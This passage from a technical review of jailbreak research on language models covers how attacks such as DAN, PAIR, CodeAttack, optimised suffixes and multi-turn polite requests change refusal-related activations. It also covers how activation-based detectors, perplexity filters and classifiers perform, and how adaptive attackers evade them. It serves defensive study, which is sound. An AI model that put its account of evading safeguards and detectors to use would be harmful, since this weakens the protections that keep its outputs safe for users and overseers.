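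If jailbreaks worked because safety training had a separate gap for each kind of strange text, they would not obviously produce such similar changes inside the model. To check that the similarity was meaningful, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery also measured the change caused by translating requests into Italian, which did not work as a jailbreak. That change was much less similar to those caused by successful jailbreaks, so moving away from English, the main language of safety data, was not enough to produce the shared change.

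Most of the similarity remained after the researchers removed the harmfulness direction from the comparison, so successful jailbreaks seem to share something besides making a request look harmless. The researchers did not identify this other factor. They also left out encoded text such as Base64, the clearest example of mismatched generalization, so the shared mechanism may not apply to the jailbreaks that best fit the theory.

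In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared a model's activations on four groups of plain instructions: harmful ones it refused, harmful ones it answered, harmless ones it answered and harmless ones it refused. At the last token of the user's instruction, the activations grouped by harm, so harmful instructions that the model answered still resembled those it refused. At the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the template tokens after the instruction, the activations grouped by whether the model would refuse or answer.

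Zhao and colleagues raise a simpler possible explanation for this pattern, which is that the activations at the later token might also track harm, but the model sometimes gets it wrong. To test this, they asked models whether an instruction could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes and "No" meaning no. Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless instruction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

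The test is stronger evidence about the harmfulness direction than about the refusal direction. Zhao and colleagues also reported that adding the refusal direction to a harmful instruction produced "No", apparently because that direction pushes a model toward negative replies. This would hide any change in how the model represented the harm. Still, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2, so they are unlikely to measure the same thing.

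Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts produced weak signs of refusal overall, but that the signs of harm remained strong for some types. In these cases the model represented the request as harmful but still answered it.

### Three attacks and three patterns

The two accounts conflict less if different jailbreaks work differently. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B for three kinds of successful attack. DAN tells the model to play a character without rules, PAIR uses another language model to reword the request, and CodeAttack hides the request in a programming task. The researchers also estimated both directions from the first 32 tokens of an answer, to follow what happened once the model began to comply.

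| Attack | Harmfulness, in the prompt | Refusal, in the prompt | Both, during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | High | Low | High |
| PAIR | Low | High | High |
| CodeAttack | Low | Low | Moderate |

The DAN jailbreak appears to suppress the refusal signal. Its prompts produced a strong harmfulness signal but a weak refusal signal, and both signals were strong once the model began to answer. Chua and colleagues conclude that the refusal signal arrived too late to change the answer.

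PAIR looks more like misreading, but the pattern is hard to reconcile with Arditi and colleagues' account of refusal. If the refusal direction controls refusal, a prompt that strongly activates it should fail as a jailbreak, yet these attacks succeeded. The strength of one direction in one layer may therefore predict a model's behavior poorly. Some of the rewording may also have made the requests milder, though the strong harmfulness signal during the answers suggests that the models still produced harmful material.

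CodeAttack best fits the mismatched generalization explanation. Pretraining text contains a lot of code, while safety data probably contain few harmful requests disguised as programming tasks. But CodeAttack prompts were not especially unusual on the two directions measured, and fell close to harmless prompts on both, as if they were ordinary coding tasks. Chua and colleagues did not measure whether the prompts were unusual in other ways.

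Further training gave mixed support to this interpretation. When Chua and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on plain harmful requests and refusals, PAIR's success rate fell from 47% to 5%, while CodeAttack's rose from 35% to 46%. Qwen-2.5-7B showed the same pattern. The added safety training in ordinary language didn't carry over to code, as this interpretation predicts. But preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, cut CodeAttack's success rate on Llama to 16%, though it made little difference on Qwen.

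Chua and colleagues' method, HARC, trains a model so that the harmfulness and refusal signals rise together. It cut PAIR's success rate on Llama to 6%, about the same as plain fine-tuning, but the model refused far fewer harmless requests. CodeAttack still succeeded 29% of the time, and its prompts produced activations close to those of harmless prompts. The researchers explain that HARC strengthens a signal the model already has, and these prompts produced almost none. They did not test HARC against attackers who know about it.

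### Whether these directions measure danger or grammar

A refusal direction can capture any difference between the harmful and harmless examples used to estimate it. Arditi and colleagues took most of their harmful instructions from safety-test datasets and their harmless ones from a general instruction dataset, so the two groups probably differed in style as well as harmfulness.

A forum analysis from 2026 argues that the resulting direction mostly reflects register, the form or style of a sentence. Its author wrote 20 sets of four sentences, each with a command and a statement about something dangerous and the same two sentences with a harmless object instead. The author measured all 80 sentences along a direction estimated in nine models. The choice between command and statement scored 0.64 and danger scored 0.08, on a scale from 0 to 1 for how much of the variation a factor explains after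 allowing for the other factors.

The method doesn't support such a broad conclusion. The author estimated the direction from pairs of short phrases, such as a refusal and an agreement, rather than from the models' activations on harmful and harmless requests, so it may differ from the one Arditi and colleagues tested. Some of the nine models had no safety training and almost never refused, yet they gave nearly the same rankings, which suggests that the direction had little to do with refusal. The author also reports no test of whether changing the direction changes a model's behavior.

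The comparison favored grammar over harmfulness because turning a command into a statement changed most of the sentence, while making it harmless changed about one word. The author averaged activations over all the tokens, which dilutes the effect of a single word, just as averaging dilutes the effect of one odd token on a perplexity score.

The author tried to answer this criticism by estimating another direction using only pairs of commands that differed in danger. Register still explained far more of the variation. But this direction came from principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. The standard version first subtracts the average vector. Here the average is the difference between dangerous and harmless commands that all the pairs share, so subtracting it could have removed what the author wanted to measure. The author doesn't specify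 whether they used the standard version.

The forum post's author suggests that jailbreaks work by turning commands into statements, which models don't refuse. But the model tested in *Mood Matters* refused nearly all harmful statements. Grammar did affect its refusals of harmless requests, so the author's concern is reasonable even though the explanation of jailbreaks is doubtful. The concern applies least to the study by Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, which used pairs of questions with similar wording and structure.

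### Leaving the region of harmful activations

The best internal evidence for the popular theory comes from Gao, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*. They argued that earlier studies disagreed because most used about 100 prompts or fewer of each type. They collected 32,507 prompts, including ordinary instructions, plain harmful requests and jailbreaks made by seven methods, and recorded Vicuna-7B's activations at the last token of each. They then projected the activations onto a map that roughly preserved the distances between them.

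The plain harmful requests clustered in a limited region, whose edge Gao and colleagues call the safety boundary. Most jailbreaks fell outside it. The separation began in the early layers and was greatest in the early and middle ones. When Gao and colleagues repeated an earlier analysis with 500 prompts of each type instead of 60, jailbreaks that had seemed to resemble harmless prompts appeared separate from both harmless and harmful ones. This fits the theory that jailbreaks put the model in an unfamiliar state.

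Gao and colleagues then tested whether leaving the region was enough to weaken refusal. They took harmful requests and moved their activations a distance r in a random direction u:

new activation = old activation + r · u

With no shift, the model resisted more than 99% of the requests. Its resistance fell as the distance grew, dropping sharply within a certain range in each layer. The sharp drop came at distances between 10 and 20 in the earliest layer and at larger distances in deeper layers. The shifts were in random directions, so they did not target refusal. This appears to be direct evidence that unusual activations make a model comply.

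Their defense is further evidence. It pulls extreme values in an activation back toward their average μ, using the function tanh, which is nearly a straight line around zero and levels off at 1 and −1:

x′ = α · tanh(β(x − μ)) + μ

With μ = 0, α = 2 and β = 0.5, a value of 0.2 barely changes, while a value of 6 becomes 1.99. Gao and colleagues report that limiting extreme values this way stopped more than 98% of jailbreaks on average and lowered general performance by less than 2%. The size of this effect suggests that extreme values play some part in the attacks.

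The results are less convincing as an explanation of jailbreaks in general. The mapping and random-shift experiments all used Vicuna-7B, an early open model that Gao and colleagues chose partly because it was easy to attack. A model with stronger safety training might keep refusing over a much wider region, or have no clear boundary.

Random shifts may also damage the model. If a large shift left it unable to process the request, it might not refuse, but it couldn't give useful help either. Some apparent successes with rare languages similarly turned out to be confused answers. To support the theory, a model shifted far enough to stop refusing would still have to give competent harmful answers.

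A random direction is also very unlike the change that a jailbreak produces. In a space with d dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random direction and any fixed one is typically about 1/√d, or about 1/64 for Vicuna-7B's 4,096-dimensional activations. A random shift of length 20 therefore moves an activation only about 0.3 along the refusal direction, and nearly all of the movement is in other directions. Successful jailbreaks, according to Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, move activations in similar directions. Random shifts and jailbreaks may both weaken refusal, but probably in different ways.

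Harmless prompts also lie largely outside the harmful region, so a jailbreak that leaves it could be moving into an unusual region or just closer to harmless prompts. Gao and colleagues found some of each, with jailbreaks scattering widely in the early layers but moving closer to harmless prompts in the middle ones.

The harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, not harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. If a harmless request with the same role-play frame or suffix also fell outside the region, that position would reflect the format and would not by itself explain why the model complied with jailbreaks. Running that comparison on several models would test the theory much better than collecting more prompts for Vicuna-7B.

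### Different weaknesses after the same safety training

If a prompt's distance from the safety data determined whether it jailbreaks a model, models with the same safety data should fail on the same prompts. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly than earlier work had, in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They started with 75 one-billion-parameter models, three pretrained on each of 25 collections of text. The three models for each collection differed only in the random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its training data.

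Chang and colleagues ran the same safety training twice on every model, changing only the order of the examples between runs. They then sampled 20 answers to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts from each of the 150 resulting models and recorded how often the model did not refuse.

Models that shared a pretraining run failed on almost the same prompts. The average correlation between their non-refusal rates was 0.984 after adjusting for sampling noise. It was 0.811 for models from different runs on the same pretraining text, and only slightly lower, at 0.779, when the text also differed. The researchers also ranked 91 jailbreak templates by success. The best template for one model was also the best for another in 67% of comparisons when only the order of the safety examples differed, but in only 27% when the models came from different pretraining runs on the same text.

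A correlation of about 0.8 is still high, so much of a prompt's success doesn't depend on the model. Some of that agreement comes from templates that work well on all the models and requests that most models readily answer. How well the safety data covers each prompt could also explain part of it. But coverage can't explain the remaining differences between models, because the prompts and safety data were the same for each one. Those differences must come from how each model learned to represent text during pretraining.

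This limits how well any fixed measure of a prompt's strangeness can predict jailbreak success. A prompt's GPT-2 perplexity, for example, would be the same whichever of the 150 models received it. The evidence comes from small models, and refusal rates don't measure whether the answers were harmful. The automated judge also missed many refusals, though two of the researchers labeled answers from four models by hand and found a similar gap.

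### Unfamiliarity, misreading or suppression

Suppression is the best-supported explanation for optimised suffixes and DAN. CodeAttack seems to work because the model misreads the request, and PAIR probably does too, although its strong refusal signal remains unexplained. Evidence that unfamiliarity has a general effect comes mainly from Vicuna-7B, and the comparisons with random suffixes and random vectors are evidence against such an effect.

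These results are compatible with mismatched generalization, because they describe what happens during an attack and not how the weakness arose. A model whose safety data contained no disguised coding tasks might never learn to represent the harm in them. A model could also learn to represent harm in many settings during pretraining but learn to refuse in only some of them, which would look like suppression. The low-resource language results in the previous section fit this second possibility, since models represented the harm but did not reliably refuse.

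## Outlier detectors that read internal activations

A fluent jailbreak can have ordinary perplexity and still produce unusual activations, so some researchers look for outliers in the activations instead of the text. The safety boundary that Gao and colleagues mapped gives some reason to try this. But their study did not compare the attacks with harmless prompts in the same format, and later work on detectors often doesn't either.

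### Distance from normal activations

An outlier detector needs a measure of how far a new activation lies from normal ones. Straight-line distance works badly because some features vary more than others, and many vary together. Mahalanobis distance corrects for both:

d(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

Here x is the new vector and μ is the average of the normal vectors. Σ is their covariance matrix, a table of how much each feature varies and how closely each pair of features varies together.

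Height and weight make a simple example. Suppose we measure both in standard deviations from the average, and their correlation is 0.8. One person is two standard deviations taller and two heavier than average, while another is two taller and two lighter. In a straight line, both are 2.83 from the average. For a person with height a and weight b, and a correlation of ρ, the formula becomes:

d² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²)

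The Mahalanobis distance is 2.1 for the first person and 6.3 for the second. The second person's height and weight are each fairly common, but they rarely occur together. If both features follow bell curves, 95% of people lie within a distance of 2.45, so a threshold there would flag only the second person.

A one-class detector applies this idea using only legitimate prompts. The developer fits μ and Σ to one set of prompts, then scores a second set. For a false-positive rate of 5%, the developer sets the threshold at the score that 95% of the second set falls below, and the detector flags any prompt that scores above it. Because the detector needs no examples of attacks, it might catch an attack that nobody has seen before. It may also flag legitimate prompts that differ from the ones the developer collected.

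Outlier detectors that rely on a covariance matrix work poorly on raw activations when the sample is small. With 4,096 numbers per activation, the matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries, too many to estimate reliably from a few hundred prompts. Researchers therefore usually reduce the activations to a few informative features first.

### Oddness without harm

*Revisiting JBShield* describes a detector called Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), which reduces each prompt to 15 numbers. They are the prompt's cosine similarities with the refusal direction at three layers of Llama-3-8B, for each of the last five tokens. The researchers fitted one cluster to 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and another to 100 plain harmful requests from a benchmark called HarmBench. A prompt's score is its Mahalanobis distance from the nearer cluster:

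score = min(d_harmless, d_harmful)

On new prompts from the same two sources, the median score was 2.7 for both harmless instructions and plain harmful requests. For 164 prompts with optimised suffixes, it was 7.1. The score therefore measures how odd a prompt is, not how harmful. The first two medians are equal largely by design, because each kind of plain request has its own cluster. A plain harmful request usually passes the detector, so the model itself has to refuse it.

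RTV caught all 164 suffix attacks with a threshold meant to flag 5% of plain prompts, and 133 (81%) with one meant to flag 1%. Its AUROC was 0.99. At the 5% threshold, it flagged 7% of the harmless test prompts and 3% of the plain harmful ones. Only the 7% is a false-positive rate in the usual sense, and because it comes from 100 prompts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 14%.

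These attacks favored RTV because the researchers had generated them with a method that weakens the refusal direction, which RTV reads. The researchers also tested nine standard attacks, with 50 prompts each. RTV caught 88% of ordinary GCG suffixes, 72% of AutoDAN prompts and 58% of PAIR prompts, so it was weakest against attacks that use fluent text. The researchers suggest that PAIR prompts produce activations much like those of harmless prompts.

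RTV also caught every harmful request in Zulu or Base64. But the harmless test prompts came from Alpaca, which is in English, so RTV may have detected the language or encoding rather than the attack. It might also have flagged an ordinary question in Zulu. The suffix results have a similar problem, because the harmless prompts did not end in gibberish. Adding random suffixes to harmless instructions would show how much of the separation comes from the format.

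Detection stayed at 97% or above with as few as 20 calibration prompts of each kind, but fell to 79% with 10. A small calibration set was enough partly because fifteen features need only 120 covariance entries, and the researchers used a standard correction for small samples.

### Ranking a prompt's neighbors

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* replaces distances with ranks. Its detector, MTK, stores the activations of 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts. To check a new prompt, MTK sorts all 1,600 by their distance from it at each layer and records the average rank of the ten nearest harmless ones. If the ten closest prompts are all harmless, the average is 5.5. If the ten nearest harmless prompts rank 31st to 40th, behind 30 harmful ones, the average is 35.5. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, so each prompt becomes a list of 32 averages.

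MTK then uses an isolation forest to look for unusual lists. An isolation forest repeatedly picks a random feature and cuts the data at a random value until it has separated the points. A point far from the rest usually needs only a few cuts, while one in a dense cluster needs many. MTK averages the number of cuts over 500 random sets and flags a list that needs too few. The researchers fitted the forest to legitimate prompts only.

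MTK is not purely an outlier detector, because it also measures similarity to known harmful requests. Its forest is trained without harmful prompts, but the ranks depend on 800 of them. Legitimate prompts mostly have low ranks, so a prompt with an unusual list of ranks usually has harmful prompts nearby at some layers. RTV, by contrast, gives a plain harmful request a low score.

MTK had an average AUROC of 0.94 over ten attacks on Llama-2-7B, and between 0.92 and 0.95 on each of three other models. On three attacks, replacing the isolation forest with one of two other standard outlier methods reduced the average AUROC from 0.94 to 0.88 or 0.81, depending on the method.

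The researchers also tested harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a request for help making a bomb-shaped cake. This test is useful because many detectors respond to alarming words. MTK flagged only 2% of these prompts and 5% of ordinary ones, while catching 95% of GCG attacks. Seven competing detectors flagged between 3% and 55% of the dangerous-sounding prompts.

MTK had an advantage because the dangerous-sounding test prompts came from OR-Bench, a benchmark that also supplied a quarter of MTK's 800 harmless reference prompts. When the researchers gave the other seven detectors OR-Bench prompts too, all seven raised fewer false alarms, but six caught fewer attacks. So the extra data probably doesn't explain all of MTK's lead, though a test on dangerous-sounding prompts from another source would be fairer.

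The overlap extended to the attacks. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* describes the reference and test prompts as coming from different datasets, but AdvBench supplied both some of the harmful reference prompts and the requests that the researchers turned into test attacks. The reference prompts clearly affect the results. When the researchers tried nine other combinations of sources, the AUROC on Llama-2-7B averaged 0.88 and fell to 0.82 for one of them.

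The legitimate prompts in the main test were OR-Bench prompts and non-toxic messages that people had sent to a chatbot. Many jailbreak methods add a long template or story to a request, so the jailbreaks could differ from the legitimate prompts in length and format as well as intent. To tell whether the detector responds to intent or to length and format, the test would also need harmless requests in the same templates.

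### Reading activations during the answer

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, found that many jailbreak prompts look harmless in a model's activations until the model starts to answer. Their detector therefore reads the activations as the model writes. It uses Mahalanobis distance, but it models harmful activations as well as normal ones, so it isn't a one-class detector. The researchers fitted one region to 8,000 harmless instructions and another to 10,000 harmful ones, after reducing each activation to 64 numbers. They also used some jailbreaks, separate from the test set, to choose eight layers to monitor. The score for each new token is:

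risk = (distance from the harmless region) − (distance from the harmful region)

A positive score means the activation is closer to the harmful region. TrajGuard averages the score over recent tokens and the eight layers, and pauses the answer only if the average stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row. A language model, by default the one TrajGuard protects, then labels the text so far as safe or unsafe. If the label is safe, the answer continues.

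At the end of the prompt, the scores of jailbreaks often overlapped with those of harmless prompts. The jailbreak scores then moved toward the harmful region, almost immediately on Vicuna-7B but only after more than 37 tokens on Llama-2-7B. This agrees with what Chua and colleagues found for some jailbreaks, and it suggests that any detector that reads only the prompt will miss some attacks, however good its features.

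TrajGuard reduced the average success rate of 12 attacks from 52% to 2% on Llama-2-7B and from 75% to 10% on Mistral-7B, with results in between on two other models. But the activation detector needed a second step, in which a language model reads the text, to keep false positives low. Liu and colleagues measured false positives on 200 Alpaca instructions and 250 questions from XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound unsafe. On Vicuna-7B, the false-positive rate rose by 18.4 percentage points without the second step and by only 1 to 1.5 points with it.

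The alarms seem to respond partly to topic. TrajGuard triggered a check of the text 0.06 times per Alpaca instruction but 0.47 times per XSTest question, though both sets were harmless. Activations may often fall near the harmful region only because the answer is about something dangerous.

In another comparison, the researchers dropped the activation monitor and had the language model read the text after every 40 tokens. The increase in false positives was the same 1 point, but the average delay per answer grew from about 190 to 750 milliseconds. The monitor's main benefit here was speed. It may also have improved detection, but the researchers did not report how many attacks succeeded without it.

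### Adaptive attackers

Adaptive attackers have defeated several detectors that read activations. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2024) showed this for Mahalanobis detectors, *Revisiting JBShield* for an earlier jailbreak detector, and *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) for an image-based detector.

RTV and MTK did better in tests by their own developers. The best adaptive attack on RTV succeeded on 7% of requests and took about 13 times as many search steps as the attack on the earlier detector. Against MTK on Llama-2-7B, at most 19% of attempts both worked and escaped detection. These results are good but tentative, because other teams have had little time to attack either detector, and many of the strong results in Tramèr's review of image detectors had depended on weak tests. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker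 with full knowledge of TrajGuard could in theory evade it.

### Changing the legitimate prompts

A detector can also fail without any attempt to evade it, simply because the legitimate prompts change. The clearest case comes from *What Intermediate Layers Know*, which measures how entropy changes from token to token inside a model. The researchers applied the model's final output step to the activations of an intermediate layer, to get a prediction of the next token at each point in the prompt. They then computed the entropy of each prediction. Their most successful score, called monotonicity, is the share of steps on which entropy moves in a chosen direction:

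monotonicity = (steps in the chosen direction) / (all steps)

For Llama-3.1-8B, the chosen direction is down, so the score is the fraction of steps on which entropy falls. If entropy goes from 6 to 5, 5.5, 4 and then 3, it falls on three of four steps, and the score is 0.75. Harmful prompts tended to score higher than ordinary harmless ones.

The researchers compared three sets of harmful requests with harmless prompts from two general collections, UltraChat and WildJailbreak. They then repeated the comparison with the harmless prompts from JailbreakBench, which resemble harmful requests in topic and wording. The average AUROC for monotonicity fell on all three models:

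| Model | UltraChat and WildJailbreak | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.941 | 0.348 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.941 | 0.347 |
| Gemma-7b | 0.759 | 0.436 |

The researchers attribute the fall to an overlap between the harmless and harmful prompts, and conclude that the score reflects a prompt's structure and not its harmfulness. But overlap alone would lower the AUROC only to about 0.5, and these values are lower. The JailbreakBench prompts showed the supposedly harmful pattern more strongly than the harmful requests did. On Llama, the AUROC against one harmful set was 0.09.

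A difference in wording or length could produce such a reversal. Many JailbreakBench prompts are short commands, such as one to explain how to dispose of hazardous medical waste. *What Intermediate Layers Know* leaves comparisons with length, topic and perplexity to future work, so the cause remains uncertain.

The study also provides little evidence about jailbreaks. The harmful prompts were plain requests, and the researchers did not check whether any model would answer them. The Llama and Gemma models were base versions, which have not had the safety training that a jailbreak is meant to overcome, so the score could not have detected the failure of a learned refusal in them.

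*Measuring the Wrong Thing* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses a better-controlled design. Its method, Active Attention Probing, inserts a short sequence of learned vectors at a fixed place before the user's message, then measures how much the last token of the prompt draws on them through attention. Because the place is fixed, the message's length and formatting don't change where the measurement is taken. A classifier trained on 1,000 safe and 1,000 harmful prompts turns the measurements into a harmfulness score. This makes the method a supervised detector rather than an outlier detector, but its controls apply to both kinds.

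When Luo and colleagues encoded only the harmful prompts, using Base64 or one of two simple ciphers, the score had an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.89. When they also encoded the harmless prompts as a control, it fell to between 0.50 and 0.52, essentially chance. With only the harmful prompts encoded, a simple statistic on the variety of characters, which uses no language model, reached at least 0.997. A detector can therefore appear to detect encoded attacks very well when it only detects encoding, and this could also explain RTV's perfect scores on Base64 and Zulu.

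Prompt length was less of a problem in this study. A classifier given only prompt length had an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.62, far below the AUROC of the harmfulness score on ordinary text.

Even a detector that ranks prompts well can have its threshold in the wrong place. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns that a threshold set on curated harmless prompts may not keep its false-positive rate on messages from real users. For example, Liu and colleagues set TrajGuard's alarm threshold to flag at most 0.5% of one set of harmless prompts, but without the second step, TrajGuard added 18.4 points to the false-positive rate on another set. RTV's rate of 7% is probably optimistic too, because the harmless prompts for both calibration and testing came from Alpaca.

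A threshold can also be too high. Luo and colleagues set a threshold using harmless prompts from outside WildJailbreak, and it caught only 3% of WildJailbreak's harmful prompts. Resetting it for WildJailbreak would have raised that to 25%.

### Detecting harm and predicting success

Luo and colleagues found that, on Llama-3.1-8B, a detector good at recognizing harmful requests did not also catch the attacks most likely to work. They took 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests from JailbreakBench and wrote each in two versions, one plain and one with a jailbreak template. The same five kinds of template appeared equally often in both groups, so a detector could not use the template to tell which requests were harmful. The model answered every prompt, and an automated judge decided whether each answer was harmful.

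The templates raised the number of harmful answers from 5 to 27 out of 100, while the AUROC for distinguishing harmful from harmless requests fell from 0.936 to 0.803. Among the 100 harmful requests with templates, the AUROC for distinguishing successful attacks from failed ones was 0.220, so the successful attacks usually scored lower.

Luo and colleagues set a filter's threshold for a 5% false-positive rate, and the filter flagged 5.7% of harmless prompts in practice. It blocked 31 of the 73 failed attacks but only 4 of the 27 successful ones, so most of the attacks it blocked would have failed anyway. It still stopped about 2.6 times as many successful attacks as random blocking would have at the same false-positive rate.

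The reversal also appeared among the plain harmful requests, so the templates did not create it, though only five of those requests succeeded. Research on refusal suggests one explanation. If a model is more likely to answer a request when it represents the request as less harmful, the requests it answers should tend to get lower harmfulness scores. Luo and colleagues similarly hypothesize that templates weaken the features the score relies on and separately change whether the model complies.

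The result does not depend on this particular way of reading attention. Four other internal measurements, including one based on refusal, had AUROCs between 0.145 and 0.248 for predicting success. The AUROC varied more between models. Using each model's own score, it was 0.078 on Qwen, where only 10 attacks succeeded, and 0.470 on Mistral, which answered 68% of harmful requests even without a template. With labels from a stricter judge, which counted only 14 of the 27 Llama successes, the AUROC was also 0.220.

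Activations contain information about which attacks will succeed. Luo and colleagues trained a new classifier on the same internal features to predict whether the attacks had worked. Its AUROC was 0.930 on requests it had not seen, 0.875 when they also left one kind of template out of the training, and 0.725 on jailbreaks from WildJailbreak. So prompt-level scores can predict success to some extent, but a developer has to train them to do so on the model being protected.

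Perplexity did not predict which jailbreaks succeeded in this study. Its AUROC was 0.487, about chance, on 350 WildJailbreak prompts, 133 of which produced harmful answers. This is direct evidence against the claim that more unusual attempts succeed more often, but it comes from one model and one collection of mostly fluent jailbreaks.

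## Filters in working systems

For the laboratory tests, researchers generated most of the attacks themselves. People who want to jailbreak a chatbot can also copy prompts shared online. *Breaking the Assumptions*, an audit from August 2026, tested six defenses against such prompts.

### A perplexity filter that never fired

The researchers gathered 100 fluent jailbreaks from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, GitHub and Discord, and tested them on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. The models ran on a single workstation, without the moderation that companies add to hosted chatbots. For each defense, the researchers wrote down the assumption it depends on and predicted how the results would look if fluent jailbreaks violated it. They made these predictions before inspecting the data so that they could not fit their explanations to the results.

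The researchers predicted that the perplexity filter would catch almost nothing at any threshold. It flagged none of 3,000 records, 346 of which were successful jailbreaks.

The 3,000 records cover the same 100 prompts on six models at five thresholds, so the filter judged only 100 different texts. A filter that catches 1% of such jailbreaks could easily catch none in a sample of 100. One model, IBM's Granite 4.1, accounts for 260 of the 346 successes.

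The audit also leaves unclear what the filter measured. It gives the standard formula for perplexity but calls the filter a "token-ratio detector", with thresholds from 2 to 10. Ordinary English usually has a perplexity above 10, so a plain perplexity filter with those thresholds would have flagged nearly everything. The thresholds are probably ratios of some kind. The audit also reports that a token-ratio heuristic filtered 803 of the records, which is hard to reconcile with a detector that flagged nothing.

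The researchers conclude that no threshold could catch these jailbreaks without blocking most legitimate traffic. This goes beyond their evidence, because they did not test the filter on legitimate traffic. Their finding that the filter missed the attacks is more credible, because the classifier Alon and Kamfonas built in 2023 also caught none of the human-written jailbreaks in its test set.

Fluent wording was not enough to make an attack work, either. With no filter, four of the six models (Gemma 4, DeepSeek-R1, OLMo 3.1 and Qwen 3.6) refused all 100 prompts, while Microsoft's Phi-4 complied with 24 and Granite with 56. Every model received the same prompts, so the prompts' perplexity under a fixed reference model can't explain the difference. The four resistant models may have met similar prompts in safety training, since these jailbreaks circulate publicly, but the researchers could not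 check this. But when the researchers spread requests over several polite messages, the same four models complied between 5% and 76% of the time.

### Random character noise

Another defense in the audit, SmoothLLM, makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each and follows the majority outcome. It is designed to stop optimised suffixes, which often fail after small changes. The audit used ten copies and changed 10% of the characters in each.

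Applying this defense to fluent jailbreaks also tests the theory that unusual inputs explain jailbreaks, because the added noise makes the text more unusual without changing the request. With the noise, Phi-4's compliance rose from 24% to 38% (p ≈ 0.03). The researchers suggest that the noise disrupts the surface wording that refusals depend on, which could be enough to make a model comply if it was already close to doing so. If they are right, more noise should increase compliance further, but they did not test that.

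The increase in Phi-4's compliance is a small piece of evidence that unusual input can by itself weaken refusal, but the effect was not consistent across models. DeepSeek-R1's compliance rose from 0% to 4%, Granite's fell from 56% to 49%, and the other three models stayed at zero. The Phi-4 increase was also the largest among 30 comparisons of a model with and without a defense, and the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons. Even if there were no real effects, one or two of the 30 would be expected to have p-values below 0.05 by chance.

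The perplexity results give another reason for doubt. Phi-4 complied 11% of the time with the perplexity filter and 24% without a defense, but the filter never fired, so it can't have caused the drop. If the 11% came from 100 prompts, the test that gave a p-value of 0.03 for the noise would give about 0.02 here. Differences between runs may be as large as the effect of the noise.

### The perplexity tests in NeMo Guardrails

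Developers can add perplexity filters to their own products with NeMo Guardrails, a software library from the chip company NVIDIA. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, part of the library's documentation, describes two tests that both use GPT-2 Large to compute perplexity. The first divides the length of the input by its perplexity:

score = length / perplexity

NVIDIA's test divides an input's length by its perplexity and flags any input that scores above 89.79. An input with a length of 2,000 and a perplexity of 20 scores 100 and is flagged. If its perplexity were 1,000, it would score 2 and pass. The test therefore flags long, predictable text, even though NVIDIA introduces it by stating that jailbreaks typically have higher perplexity. This makes sense for role-play jailbreaks, which can be long passages of ordinary prose, but the popular theory implies that a filter should flag unpredictable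 text instead.

At the default threshold, the test caught 31% of the jailbreaks in NVIDIA's data and flagged 7.4% of the other prompts. If one prompt in a hundred were a jailbreak, the test would catch about 31 jailbreaks and flag about 737 legitimate prompts in every 10,000. The true false-positive rate may be lower, because a manual check of the false alarms found some mislabeled examples. The check also found many prompts that read like a developer's instructions to a model. NVIDIA considers the test generally safe for simple question answering.

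The second test measures windowed perplexity only at the beginning and end of an input. It applies to inputs of more than 20 words and flags those in which either end has a perplexity above 1,845.65. NVIDIA reports that it catches 49 of 50 GCG attacks, with a false-positive rate of 0.04%.

NVIDIA set the threshold at the second-lowest score among the same 50 attacks it used to measure detection, so the filter was bound to catch 49 of them. The false-positive rate is more informative, and is far below the 6% to 9% that Jain and colleagues found with their stricter thresholds. But a threshold this loose mainly stops attackers who don't try to evade it. Boreiko and colleagues found that gibberish adapted to a filter with a similarly low false-positive rate usually got past it.

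The documentation lists several other limits. Both tests are for English only and raise significantly more false alarms on other languages and on computer code. When a separate server ran the tests, a check took about a tenth of a second on average with a graphics processor and two seconds without one. If the library can't reach the detector, it lets the request through without notifying the application.

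NVIDIA also offers a trained jailbreak classifier, which it describes as ready for commercial use. The classifier uses an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning and style, instead of perplexity. NeMo Guardrails has two engines for running checks, and one of them supports the classifier but not the perplexity tests.

Google has tested a perplexity filter on Gemini 2.0 against indirect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material a model reads for a user, such as an email. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that three automated attacks succeeded against the filter 65%, 98% and nearly 100% of the time, without being adapted to it. Another defense, a user instruction classifier, kept the success rate of all three below 1%. These results don't show how well the filter would work against jailbreaks or whether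 Google uses one in its products.

### Classifiers trained to recognize harmful content

Anthropic has published more about its jailbreak filters than most companies, and the filters it describes classify text by its subject. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wrote a list of permitted and forbidden content, which they call a constitution. For chemical weapons, for example, it permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids explaining how to obtain restricted chemicals. The researchers had a language model write thousands of example requests and answers based on the list, then trained two classifiers on them. One checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

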